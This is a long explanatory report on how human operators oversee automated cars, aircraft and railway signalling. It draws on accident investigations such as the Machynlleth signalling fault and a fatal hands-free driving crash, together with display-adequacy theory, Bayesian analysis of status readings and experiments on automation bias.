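# Human oversight of automated vehicles and aircraft: can operators verify what the controller is doing?

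## Who oversees automated vehicles and aircraft, and what they see

Human oversight of automated vehicles and aircraft means that a person watches an automatic control system and steps in when it goes wrong. The controller is the system that works out how the vehicle or aircraft should move. The operator is the person who oversees it, who may be a pilot, a driver, a railway signaller, or someone at a desk hundreds of miles away. Operators can rarely observe a controller's calculations, so they depend on what they can see for themselves and on a status display, meaning any indication of the controller's mode, health, perception or plan. Pilots and signallers have worked this way for decades. The practice is newer on the roads, but it is growing fast. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla had more than 1,500 autonomous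 vehicles registered in Texas in November 2026, up from 42 in May.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes a railway incident in Wales that shows the operator's difficulty in a simple form. Late on 19 October 2017, the computer that ran the signalling on the Cambrian lines restarted itself. This computer radioed each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, and equipment on board supervised the train's speed against that limit. Before trains could move again, the signallers at Machynlleth had to confirm that seven temporary speed restrictions had been restored. These restrictions slowed trains near level crossings to give people time to get across. The signallers' screen showed green flags for all seven, matching the printed list beside the terminal, and the button that released the trains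 was active. The signallers let the service resume, but the signalling computer held none of the seven restrictions. The next morning, three trains ran over the line without any driver reporting a problem. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault in the information on his display. No accident resulted.

### Three senses of "acting as intended"

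Whether a controller is acting as intended depends on whether the standard is what the operator commanded, what the designer specified, or what is safe in the situation. The signalling system at Machynlleth did not meet any of these standards. Trains did not receive the restrictions the signallers had entered, the release button was active when the data disagreed although the design called for it to stay inactive, and a train approached a level crossing far too fast.

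A controller can also do what it was commanded and specified to do and still be involved in a fatal crash. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode, which Ford calls BlueCruise, hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of a Texas interstate and killed the Honda's driver. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), puts the speed at impact at 74.7 mph. The Ford had held its lane and an almost constant speed, which is what a driver asks for by switching the mode on. It also followed its specification. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and needless braking endangers the traffic behind.

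A separate emergency braking function was switched on but did not act either. The module that should have recorded what the sensors detected stored nothing from the crash, so nobody knows whether the car detected the Honda. Even if it had, the cruise control would not have responded above 65 mph, and the driver had little chance of knowing this. The owner's manual warned that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph rule.

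### The oversight roles

Airline pilots have the most help. Two of them sit in front of instruments that show speed, altitude and attitude, along with short labels that name the active modes. A mode is a set of rules the controller follows, such as holding an altitude or descending at a chosen rate. The same number dialled into an autopilot can produce very different descents in different modes. Pilots learn to cross-check, which means comparing what the controller reports with another source, such as the other pilot's instruments, a standby instrument or the view outside. In cruise they often have minutes to work out what is happening, but close to the ground they may have seconds. They can select another mode, or disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

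A driver's role depends on how much of the driving the car does. The standards body SAE International defines levels from 0 to 5, which Campbell, Brown and colleagues (2018) summarise in *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving*. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3 an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task in some circumstances; the driver may stop watching but must be ready to take over when given notice. At Level 4 the ADS needs no human driver within its stated conditions. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, call the line between Levels 2 and 3 "both highly technical and highly tenuous" and ask how a driver who has stopped watching the road is supposed to know what action the situation requires.

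A Level 2 driver sees mostly an icon. In the cars that Carsten and Martens reviewed, a coloured steering wheel meant that the system was on and had found the lane markings. When a Volvo S90 or a Mercedes E-Class lost the markings, the wheel turned from green to grey, and a driver who was watching the road, as instructed, would notice only by chance. Without an accompanying sound, the first sign might be the car drifting out of its lane. This comes close to a silent failure, a fault or misperception for which the controller gives no warning. Tesla's display showed the surrounding vehicles in detail, but the driver had to work out what the car had not detected. These designs date from 2018 and the graphics have since changed, but it is still difficult to notice what a display leaves out.

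Drivers can override everything the controller does, since the brake and steering wheel still work, but they have little time to do so. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, cite research suggesting that 8 to 10 seconds is enough to take over comfortably after a request from a Level 3 system. A system that fails silently makes no request. Before the San Antonio crash, the Ford was covering about 33 metres every second, and its driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 of the last five seconds. His attention was mostly on the navigation screen. The car had a camera to detect such inattention, but the NTSB found that a 0.2-second glance at the road reset its five-second timer. The system gave no alert in those five seconds and recorded him as attentive.

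Safety drivers sit behind the wheel of vehicles under test and of robotaxis that companies do not yet run without them. All of Tesla's robotaxis in California carried safety drivers in autumn 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* (2026). Safety drivers have the same view, controls and few seconds to act as any other driver, but they are paid to watch. Bloomfield and colleagues give two reasons why they watch less well as the vehicle improves. First, interventions become rare, so vigilance fades and real warnings look like false alarms. Safety drivers also lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around them, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Second, engineers fix the faults that safety drivers notice, so the remaining faults are increasingly ones that people are bad at noticing.

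Remote assistants give an ADS information or advice while it goes on driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, as of February 2026. That is one person for about 43 vehicles, far too many to watch, and Waymo does not claim that its assistants watch them. They respond when the driving system requests help and do not passively monitor live feeds, according to the summary of Waymo's account in Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. The system resolves most requests before a person answers. If the controller misreads the road without detecting a problem, it sends no request, so the assistants are not alerted. Waymo's staff also "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers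 in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes the company. The vehicle can reject their suggestions, which is the safe response when the advice is bad. All seven companies that answered a US Senate inquiry said that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, though Senator Markey's office (2026) points to a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle that casts doubt on the claim.

In remote driving, a distant human directly controls a vehicle's motion using camera images sent over a network. Tesla allows it at up to 10 mph and describes it as a last resort, according to TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026). The vehicle is usually stopped when the remote driver takes over, so the driver has time to look. Once it moves, the network delay matters even at these speeds. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its overseas centres. With the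 same delay, a remote driver's view would lag a vehicle moving at 9 mph by about one metre. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026), citing the site Electrek, lists a collision with a construction barrier at 9 mph. Waymo's nearest equivalent is a tool that lets trained staff move a blocked vehicle forward at up to 2 mph with the steering angle fixed. The company said in February that it had used the tool only in training.

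Signallers oversee trains from a screen, without seeing the vehicles themselves. The two at Machynlleth had a diagram of the line with trains and flags on it. They could set routes, impose speed restrictions and keep trains waiting. After the restart, they took until about 23:19 to release three stationary trains, so they had minutes and a written procedure, whereas the driver in San Antonio had seconds and barely looked. They were still no better informed than the driver, because everything on their screen supported the same wrong conclusion.

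### From sensor to screen

The reason was the route the information took. A signaller typed a restriction into a terminal. A server processed it, saved a copy and passed it to the signalling computer, which stored it and included it in the permissions it radioed to trains. The display depended on the signalling computer reporting its stored restrictions back to the server, where a program compared them with what the signallers had typed. The terminal then showed a green flag where the two matched and a red one where they did not.

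Temporary restrictions were stored in memory that a restart erases, so the server had to send them again after each restart. On 19 October the program that resent them had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch could not be certain, because staff deleted the database while restoring the service and later data overwrote the logs. The same program also made the comparison for the display, so the fault disabled the check as well as the sending of restrictions. No restrictions went out, no fresh report came back, and the terminal kept showing the flags from before the restart.

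One clue was the way the flags reappeared. Normally they turned red, vanished, and came back one by one, but this time they all came back at once, in green. Watching for this was not part of the signallers' procedure. Another clue was an error message that appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works.

The printed list came from outside the software, but it recorded only what the restrictions should be. To check what the signalling computer actually held, the signallers had only the screen. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had nevertheless relied on their check to reach the required level of safety. On a French high-speed line with a similar system, engineers had removed the need for a human check by moving the restrictions into memory that survives a restart. Ansaldo STS thought the same change was unnecessary in Wales because the signallers were checking.

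In a car the path starts further out, with a camera or a radar, and a mismatch can creep in at more points:

- The sensor may miss an object, or return too weak a signal at night or at long range.
- The software that interprets the signal may not reach the confidence it needs. Ford told the NTSB that, in conditions like those of the San Antonio crash, it would not expect current emergency braking systems to be sure enough of a stationary car to act.
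- The controller may have the object and follow a rule that leaves it out, like the one above 65 mph.
- The brakes or the steering may not carry out what the controller commands.
- The software behind the display may pass on old data, as in Wales, or only part of the picture.
- The screen may show the right thing in a form that nobody notices, such as a wheel going from green to grey.

Ford's hands-free mode stays on as long as the car is centred between visible lane markings on a suitable road and the driver appears to be watching the road. None of these conditions depends on whether there is a stopped car ahead, so the icon can correctly show that the mode is on until impact.

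### What a display can report

Much of the difficulty in oversight comes from operators mistaking one kind of report for another. A display can show a command, a mode, a self-test result or a measured effect, and each leaves the operator uncertain about something different.

| Report | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The altitude a pilot has dialled in | Whether the controller received it and carried it out |
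| Mode | The hands-free icon in the Ford | Whether the rules of that mode suit the situation |
| Self-test result | The green flags at Machynlleth | Whether the test ran at all, and on current data |
| Measured effect | The needle of a speedometer | Whether the sensor is right, and whether the effect is the one that the situation calls for |

A train driver's dial on the Cambrian lines combines two of these. The needle shows the train's actual speed, which is a measured effect, and a marker on the rim shows the maximum speed the signalling system permits, which is a command. On the fourth train, the marker correctly showed the command the signalling computer had sent, but the command was wrong. A driver could discover this only by remembering the restriction from the weekly printed notices.

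Staff later re-entered the restrictions by hand, and the flags came up green again. This time they also sent a test train down the line at reduced speed while its driver confirmed that each restriction appeared on the cab display. The test was not fully independent because it still used the signalling system's own radio link, but it checked what reached the train without relying on the server's own status report.

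### Kinds of evidence

Researchers and investigators have studied different parts of the operator's problem in different ways. Theorists examine whether even a perfect observer could use a given display to tell a sound controller from a faulty one. Experimenters plant a fault and record which pilots or drivers notice it and how fast, which allows clean comparisons, but the participants know that they are in a study. Accident investigations cover real operators under real pressure, but only when something went wrong. Records from vehicles in service cover far more driving but are incomplete because companies withhold some figures. For example, none of the seven companies in the Senate inquiry disclosed how often remote assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

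Newer studies test the machines more than the people. Some test whether the explanations produced by learned controllers, which get some or all of their behaviour from training on data, match what the controllers do. Others test runtime monitors, automatic checks that can warn the operator or switch to a simpler fallback while the vehicle is moving. Regulators have to decide how much of this counts as proof, often by asking the manufacturer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

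## What a status display can and cannot prove

### The irony of monitoring

Much of the theory of human oversight goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about process plants. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts that in 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed comparing people and machines function by function to decide which should do what. Bainbridge objected to this common way of dividing work because designers who think operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the rest, much of which is monitoring. The designer installs a controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

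In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators cannot reliably monitor an automatic controller, partly because of the limits of attention. Research on vigilance had shown that when a display hardly ever changes, even keen observers stop watching it effectively after roughly 30 minutes. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators are poor at monitoring equipment that has worked well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

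Operators also need to know the right value to spot a wrong one. A designer can show the target next to the actual reading. But a computer that can generate the target can also make the comparison, so the operator has little reason to look.

Lisanne Bainbridge's most serious point in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is that nobody can check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because it makes decisions faster than a person can, on more variables and by more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator's judgement is worth. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

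How far this applies to vehicles depends on what "acting as intended" means. No pilot can recompute an autopilot's outputs as they appear, so Bainbridge seems right that operators cannot check a controller against its designer's specification in real time. Checking it against a command is easier, because a pilot who asked for a descent can see that the aircraft is climbing. Checking for safety falls between the two. Almost any driver knows that a car should brake for a stationary vehicle, so human judgement is adequate there, though it may not be for a chemical reactor, but the driver lacks the time to use it.

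Bainbridge also noted that a controller hides a disturbance by correcting for it, a problem that grows as controllers improve. The readings stay steady while the controller makes larger and larger corrections, and by the time a trend appears, the operator may be unable to stop it. She wanted controllers to detect their own unusual corrections and to "fail obviously".

### Replies to Bainbridge

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed missing feedback rather than automation itself. In one of his cases, from 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In another, an autopilot was quietly correcting for a fuel leak that had put an airliner about 2,000 pounds out of balance. Norman suggested that a first officer flying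 by hand would probably have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the captain would have looked for the reason.

Norman's cases support this reply less than they first appear to. Autopilots of that kind physically turned the control wheel, so both crews had the information in front of them. Norman grants this, and says the crews lacked anyone or anything to comment on it. He also grants that nobody yet knew how to provide such comment well, and that adding alarms, each with its own single threshold, had made matters worse. A running commentary from the controller would be one more thing for a bored operator to tune out. When Norman later wrote about automated cars with human overseers, he said he had argued that automation "was most dangerous when it was mostly there", because overseers learn complacency. This is close to Bainbridge's position.

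Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute to Bainbridge's paper of the same title, compares her predictions with later accidents. On one cruise ship, the captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea state into the navigation system. The system followed the crew's commands, but it made wider turns than they expected. The officer who took over the watch did not know about the settings. He switched to manual steering and made the swings worse, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured. Bainbridge had warned that an operator who takes over may make the process oscillate, and may then be unable to tell whether the system is faulty or his own corrections are misjudged.

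Accidents like this show that the problem is real, but not how common it is, since nobody investigates the flights and voyages on which monitoring worked. Norman himself points out that airline accident rates fell as automation spread. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, because automation can make travel safer overall while leaving the person in charge poorly placed to catch the failures that remain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same case about people who oversee software agents, and adds that overseeing weakens the abilities it requires.

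### When two states look the same

A display may be inadequate even for an operator who never tires, misses nothing and reasons perfectly. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani give a formal way to check whether a display is adequate. They set aside graphics and consider only the information that reaches the user, including information from manuals and training.

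A display has fewer indications than the controller has internal states, so some states must look alike. This is harmless if those states require the same action from the operator, both now and after any later event. If two states require different actions and the operator cannot tell them apart, the display is inadequate.

A hypothetical motorway assistant has five states. Its designer first chose a display that shows green when the car is moving and HOLD when it is stationary.

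| State | What the car does | What the driver should do | First display | Repaired display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Keeps its distance, or holds the set speed on a clear road | Watch | Green | Green |
| Radar blocked | Holds the set speed whatever is ahead | Take over | Green | Amber |
| Short stop | Stands behind another car, and will pull away by itself | Watch | HOLD | Green |
| Long stop | Has stood for over three seconds, and will no longer pull away by itself | Watch | HOLD | HOLD |
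| Ready | Stands with a clear road ahead, waiting for a button press | Press the button | HOLD | PRESS |

The first display fails for Tracking and Radar blocked, which are both green although one of them requires the driver to take over. It also fails for Long stop and Ready. Short stop and Long stop are a subtler case. The driver should do the same thing in both, but when the car ahead leaves, a car in Short stop pulls away, while a car in Long stop goes to Ready and waits. A driver who has learned that HOLD means the car will stay put could be reaching for a dropped phone when it moves.

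The repaired display needs only four indications. Tracking and Short stop can share the green light because the driver watches in both, and when the car ahead leaves, both lead to Tracking. Heymann and Degani's procedure finds such groupings systematically. It lists every pair of states and strikes out those that call for different actions. Then it strikes out any pair that a shared event would turn into a pair already struck out, and it repeats this step until nothing changes. States can share an indication only if every pair among them survives. The resulting interface is sufficient for the task and no more complicated than necessary.

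Including the manual matters because a driver who knew the 65 mph rule of the Ford in San Antonio could have told from the speedometer when it applied. Neither the hands-free icon nor the manual revealed the rule, so the display and manual together failed the test, although each instrument was accurate.

Strauch describes a pipeline accident in which the same alarms could indicate two conditions with opposite remedies. In 2010 a pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and set off alarms in a control room in Edmonton. Those alarms could also mean a gap in the flow of oil, which operators close by raising the pressure. The operators believed for more than 17 hours that a gap was the cause, and they ran the pumps for almost an hour and a half in total. More than 800,000 gallons of oil escaped.

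### What watching over time adds

An operator can use a sequence of indications to distinguish states that look identical at any single moment. Control engineers call a system observable if a record of its outputs over a finite period is enough to determine its internal state.

If a train moves at constant speed, an operator can calculate that speed from two position readings taken a second apart. A speedometer record, however long, isn't enough to determine the train's position unless the operator also knows where it started. In standard notation, the state x changes as x′ = Ax and the operator sees y = Cx. With n state variables, the system is observable when the rows of C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked together, have rank n. The train's state has two variables, position and speed, so n is 2. Measuring position gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have rank 2. Measuring speed gives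 (0, 1) and (0, 0), which have rank 1, so the position remains unknown.

In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues defined a matching idea for faults, called diagnosability. A fault is diagnosable if, within a bounded number of events after it occurs, the record rules out every fault-free explanation. If a faulty run and a fault-free run can keep producing the same record indefinitely, the fault is not diagnosable.

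The blocked radar fails this test with the first display. On an empty road, the light is green and the speed is steady with or without the fault, so a driver can notice a difference only when there is something to brake for. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and would normally start braking 100 metres short of a stationary vehicle. A driver who waits until that point to see whether it brakes, and takes 1.5 seconds to react, has 55 metres left. Stopping at 7 metres per second squared takes about 64 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at roughly 41 km/h. The driver can detect the fault, but too late to avoid the collision, and would have to brake before there was any evidence that the controller had failed to be safe.

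Operators can sometimes learn more by intervening as a test. In Norman's fuel-leak case, the captain noticed that the wheel was turned to the right and had the first officer disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll, which confirmed the imbalance. With the autopilot connected, the aircraft would have flown level whether or not it was balanced. A driver can run a similar test by switching off lane-keeping on a quiet road, but this is hardly practical in the last few seconds before a crash.

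### What the method leaves out

Even the repaired display can light the amber lamp only if the software detects that the radar is blocked. If a layer of slush produces the same signal as an empty road, the controller has no variable that could trigger the lamp. The vehicle then needs another sensor, because rearranging the screen can't supply the missing information.

The table also has a row for Radar blocked only because somebody thought of it. If the designer had left it out, the model would have had four states and the repaired display would have passed, even though the driver would have been no safer. A proof of adequacy covers only the states in the model, and the most dangerous states may be ones nobody imagined. At Machynlleth, a model that included a state in which the checking program had stopped and the flags were out of date would have exposed the problem at once, because green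 flags would have stood both for restrictions the signalling computer held and for those it had lost.

The size of a system also limits what can be verified. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, review methods that search a model for every combination of machine conditions and human actions that could end in failure. Each part added to the system multiplies the number of combinations. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, tried this on a programmable pain-relief pump and had to simplify their first models, which were too large for the software to check. A car in traffic is a much larger system. Controllers that learn from data are even harder to check because nobody lists their states, and *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) counts the opaqueness of AI's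 limitations among the new ironies it describes.

The test also assumes a perfect observer, so a failed test is more informative than a passed one. A real driver may miss the light even if a perfect observer could tell the two states apart, but training will not help a driver distinguish states that a perfect observer could not.

### How much a normal reading is worth

Few displays are either perfect or useless, so it helps to put numbers on them. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a normal reading on the odds of a fault, meaning the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault:

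odds of a fault after the reading = odds before × P(display normal | fault) / P(display normal | no fault)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. When the ratio is 1, a normal reading gives no information about whether there is a fault. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly a normal reading is evidence against a fault.

Suppose a controller has a fault on 1 trip in 10,000, and its display reads normal on 95% of faulty trips and 99.9% of fault-free ones. These figures are invented, but a display that misses most faults is plausible where most faults are silent. A normal reading then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.999, or about 0.951, and lowers the chance of a fault from 0.0100% to about 0.0095%.

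Out of a million trips, about 100 are faulty, and the display reads normal on 95 of them. It also reads normal on about 998,900 of the 999,900 sound trips. An operator who sees a normal reading can be more than 99.99% confident that the trip is sound, but would be almost as confident with the display switched off, because nearly all of that confidence comes from the controller's record.

An independent instrument shares no sensor or software with the controller. If one replaced the display, missed 10% of faults and had the same false alarm rate as the display, it would read normal on only 10 of the 100 faulty trips. A normal reading would then lower the chance of a fault tenfold, to about 0.0010%.

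The display gives a warning on 5 faulty trips and about 1,000 sound ones. A warning therefore raises the chance of a fault about fiftyfold, but 199 out of 200 warnings are still false. The independent instrument gives a warning on 90 faulty trips and about 1,000 sound ones, so roughly one in 12 of its warnings is genuine.

This makes it hard to call operators complacent for ignoring the display. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) uses a working definition of complacency in which an operator checks the automation less often than is optimal, and performance suffers. An operator who checked the display on every one of those million trips would catch 5 faults out of 100 and deal with 1,000 false alarms, so better discipline would hardly change the result.

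A good instrument matters most when there is already reason for suspicion. Suppose a signalling computer lost its speed restrictions in one of every ten restarts. After a normal reading from the poor display, the chance that the restrictions were missing would still be about 9.6%, compared with about 1.1% after a normal reading from the independent instrument. Unlike a fixed habit of checking, a procedure that calls for an independent check after every restart reflects this difference.

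The same calculation applies to signals from people. In one of Norman's cases, a commuter aircraft came in too low over Cape Cod in 1979 while the captain did not answer the first officer's callouts. The captain was incapacitated and may already have been dead. But he hardly ever answered callouts when he was well, so his silence had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gave the first officer almost no reason for alarm.

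### Two displays that share a sensor

Adding a second display seems an obvious improvement. Whether it is one depends on how often the second display reads normal on the faulty trips that the first has already missed:

P(both normal | fault) = P(first normal | fault) × P(second normal | fault and first normal)

If both displays draw on the same sensor through the same software, the last term is 1, because the second display misses every fault the first one misses. A second normal reading therefore leaves the odds unchanged, but someone who does not know about the shared sensor may count it as fresh confirmation.

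Separate software helps only a little if the sensor causes most of the misses. The better instrument in the example misses 10 faults in 100. Suppose the sensor causes 9 of those misses and the instrument's own software causes 1. A second instrument with the same sensor but different software would miss the same 9 faults and almost certainly catch the tenth, so the pair would miss about 9. If the second instrument had its own sensor and its misses were unrelated to those of the first, the pair would miss only about 1.

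The rank test leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a speed sensor has a constant unknown error b, so the dial shows v + b when the true speed is v. A reading of 80 km/h fits a true speed of 80 with no error, or a true speed of 90 with an error of minus 10. A second dial on the same sensor only repeats the same equation, so operators cannot separate v from b, however long they watch. A satellite receiver that measures v directly adds a new equation, and subtracting its reading from the dial's gives b.

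Bainbridge came close to this argument in 1983, when she endorsed a suggestion that plants should wire the main process readings directly to their dials and keep computer screens for numerical detail. A directly wired dial keeps working when the computer fails. But it still depends on its sensor, and if the controller uses the same sensor, a bad measurement will affect both.

Separate sensors can also fail together. Fog affects two cameras at once, ice can block neighbouring probes, and two engineering teams can make the same wrong assumption. Instruments are poor checks on each other if they tend to miss the same faults, and a wiring diagram only partly shows whether they do. Shared sensors have contributed to accidents, covered below. A similar dependence can weaken automatic monitors and learned controllers' explanations of their own behaviour.

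Pilots can check a status display against standby instruments. Drivers have a speedometer, but it doesn't show whether the car has detected a stopped vehicle ahead. Their best independent check is the view through the windscreen, which works only if they watch the road as closely as they would when driving themselves.

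## Experiments with pilots and monitoring tasks

Airline pilots have more ways to cross-check a controller than drivers do, and researchers have used simulators to test how well those checks work.

### How pilots check the automation

In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises airlines on how crews should monitor an aircraft's path. Under this guidance, which is not law, one pilot flies, often by directing the autopilot, and the other monitors. Both have to keep track of where the aircraft is going.

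When the pilot flying selects a new mode, the setting on the control panel shows only what the pilot asked for. Both pilots therefore read the flight mode annunciator, the row of mode labels at the top of the main flight display, and then compare the speed, altitude and attitude with what those modes should produce. This routine misses a fault only if the command, the mode labels and the measured effects all appear consistent. In one of the FAA's examples, a pilot expects a level turn to the right, but the aircraft starts rolling left and pitching up while the power increases. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and flies by hand.

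Crews often call out mode changes so that both pilots know about them. The FAA warns that pilots sometimes drop these calls when they get busy, which is when they need them most. Some airlines now ask for a call only when a change is unexpected or comes at a critical moment, such as an abandoned landing. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, considers the call less important than whether pilots understand what a mode will do and which mode will follow it.

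Pilots also check whether a computer's output is reasonable by comparing it with a rule of thumb. An airliner needs roughly three nautical miles to descend 1,000 feet, so a pilot should question a computed descent from 30,000 feet that starts only 50 miles out. These checks catch large errors but miss small ones. The FAA also gives an example of a rule for people, in which the other pilot takes control if the pilot flying fails to respond to two challenges in a row. Such a rule would have given the first officer in Norman's Cape Cod case a reason to act.

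Boeing's *767 Operations Manual* (1999) has a checklist for airspeed readings that the crew suspects are wrong. The pilots compare the captain's and first officer's displays with the standby indicator, and distrust any display that differs from it by more than 15 knots. *Degraded Flight Instrument Display* gives the reasoning: if the captain's reading agrees with the standby and the first officer's does not, the crew assumes that the first officer's is faulty. This majority vote gives the wrong answer if the two instruments that agree have the same fault.

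Boeing therefore includes a check that does not use the airspeed sensors. In steady flight, an aircraft's pitch attitude and thrust largely determine its speed, so an airspeed reading that does not fit them is suspect. If the crew cannot tell which airspeed is right, they set the pitch and thrust from a table and ignore the airspeed displays. But no single warning message calls up this checklist, so the pilots have to suspect a problem first. Some of the signs, such as a disagreement between the two pilots' displays, are easy to miss unless someone is comparing them. In 2021 Airbus added an instruction for the monitoring pilot to scan the airspeed indications during the take-off roll, according to *Instruction and guidance for unreliable airspeed on take-off* from the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator.

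Most of these comparisons test whether the displays agree with each other. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this coherence and distinguishes it from correspondence, or agreement with the outside world. A pilot in cloud can seldom check correspondence directly. Mosier argues that modern instruments are accurate enough that coherence can substitute for it, provided that the pilot compares everything relevant and knows where the systems can mislead. These conditions are demanding, and experimenters have mostly tested the first, whether pilots compare everything relevant.

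### Complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the experimenters measured how many of those the participants caught. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

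After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had a constant detection rate caught far fewer of its failures than those whose routine had a varying rate. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

This complicates Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display, because competition from other work, rather than fatigue from watching, seems to have impaired monitoring here. Both findings can be true, since an experimenter has to plant enough malfunctions to measure detection, and these give people something to watch for. Airline pilots face both problems, with long quiet stretches in cruise and several tasks at once near the ground.

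### Following the aid instead of the gauges

Automation bias means accepting an automatic indication without checking other available evidence. It leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicts.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that separates these errors from ordinary inattention. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

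Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| The aid's performance | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 40% of the six events it did not flag, while students without it noticed nearly all of them. Both groups had the same information on the screen, so the aid had changed how students monitored it. The aid also did not improve their tracking of the target or make the work feel easier.

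The students who had the aid still did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and losing about six where it was wrong. If those rates held, the aid would improve the total score as long as it failed on fewer than about 20% of events. But an average is a poor guide in an aircraft, because one missed engine failure can matter more than many slow responses to routine prompts.

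The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. Telling people that a system is fallible may therefore do little unless it also convinces them that they are still responsible for checking.

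*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested pilots of modern airliners, rather than students, in simulated flights where the automation made errors. One error was a false engine-fire message that the engine instruments contradicted. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), although they said afterwards that the message alone would not have been enough to justify shutting it down.

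A pilot might reasonably shut the engine down on weak evidence, because airliners can fly on one engine and an uncontrolled fire can destroy them. But checking the instruments takes seconds, and the pilots said they would want more evidence than the message. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A pilot's sincere account of having cross-checked a warning is therefore weak evidence that the check took place.

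### Where pilots look

Eye trackers record where pilots look, so researchers don't have to rely on pilots' unreliable memories. In a 2007 eye-tracking study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour simulator scenario with many awkward automation events. The pilots looked at basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to verify modes they had selected or notice changes the automation made on its own. Sometimes they looked at a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

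A year earlier, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker had tracked the eyes of two-pilot crews and found that they also relied little on the mode labels. The crews paid the labels particularly little attention when they were not expecting a change, but they had various other ways to keep track of what the autopilot was doing.

Experienced pilots who don't read a mode label may still be monitoring the automation. A pilot who selects a descent expects the nose to drop, the thrust to fall and the altimeter reading to decrease. If the pilot sees all of that happen, they have checked the command's effect, which is better evidence about the command than a label is. A pilot who knows the route may also know when each mode change is due and not need to read it. The FAA accepts part of this argument, saying that a crew may not need to call out a change that they have briefed and that happens as expected.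 Counting every missed glance as a monitoring failure would overstate how often pilots lose track of the automation.

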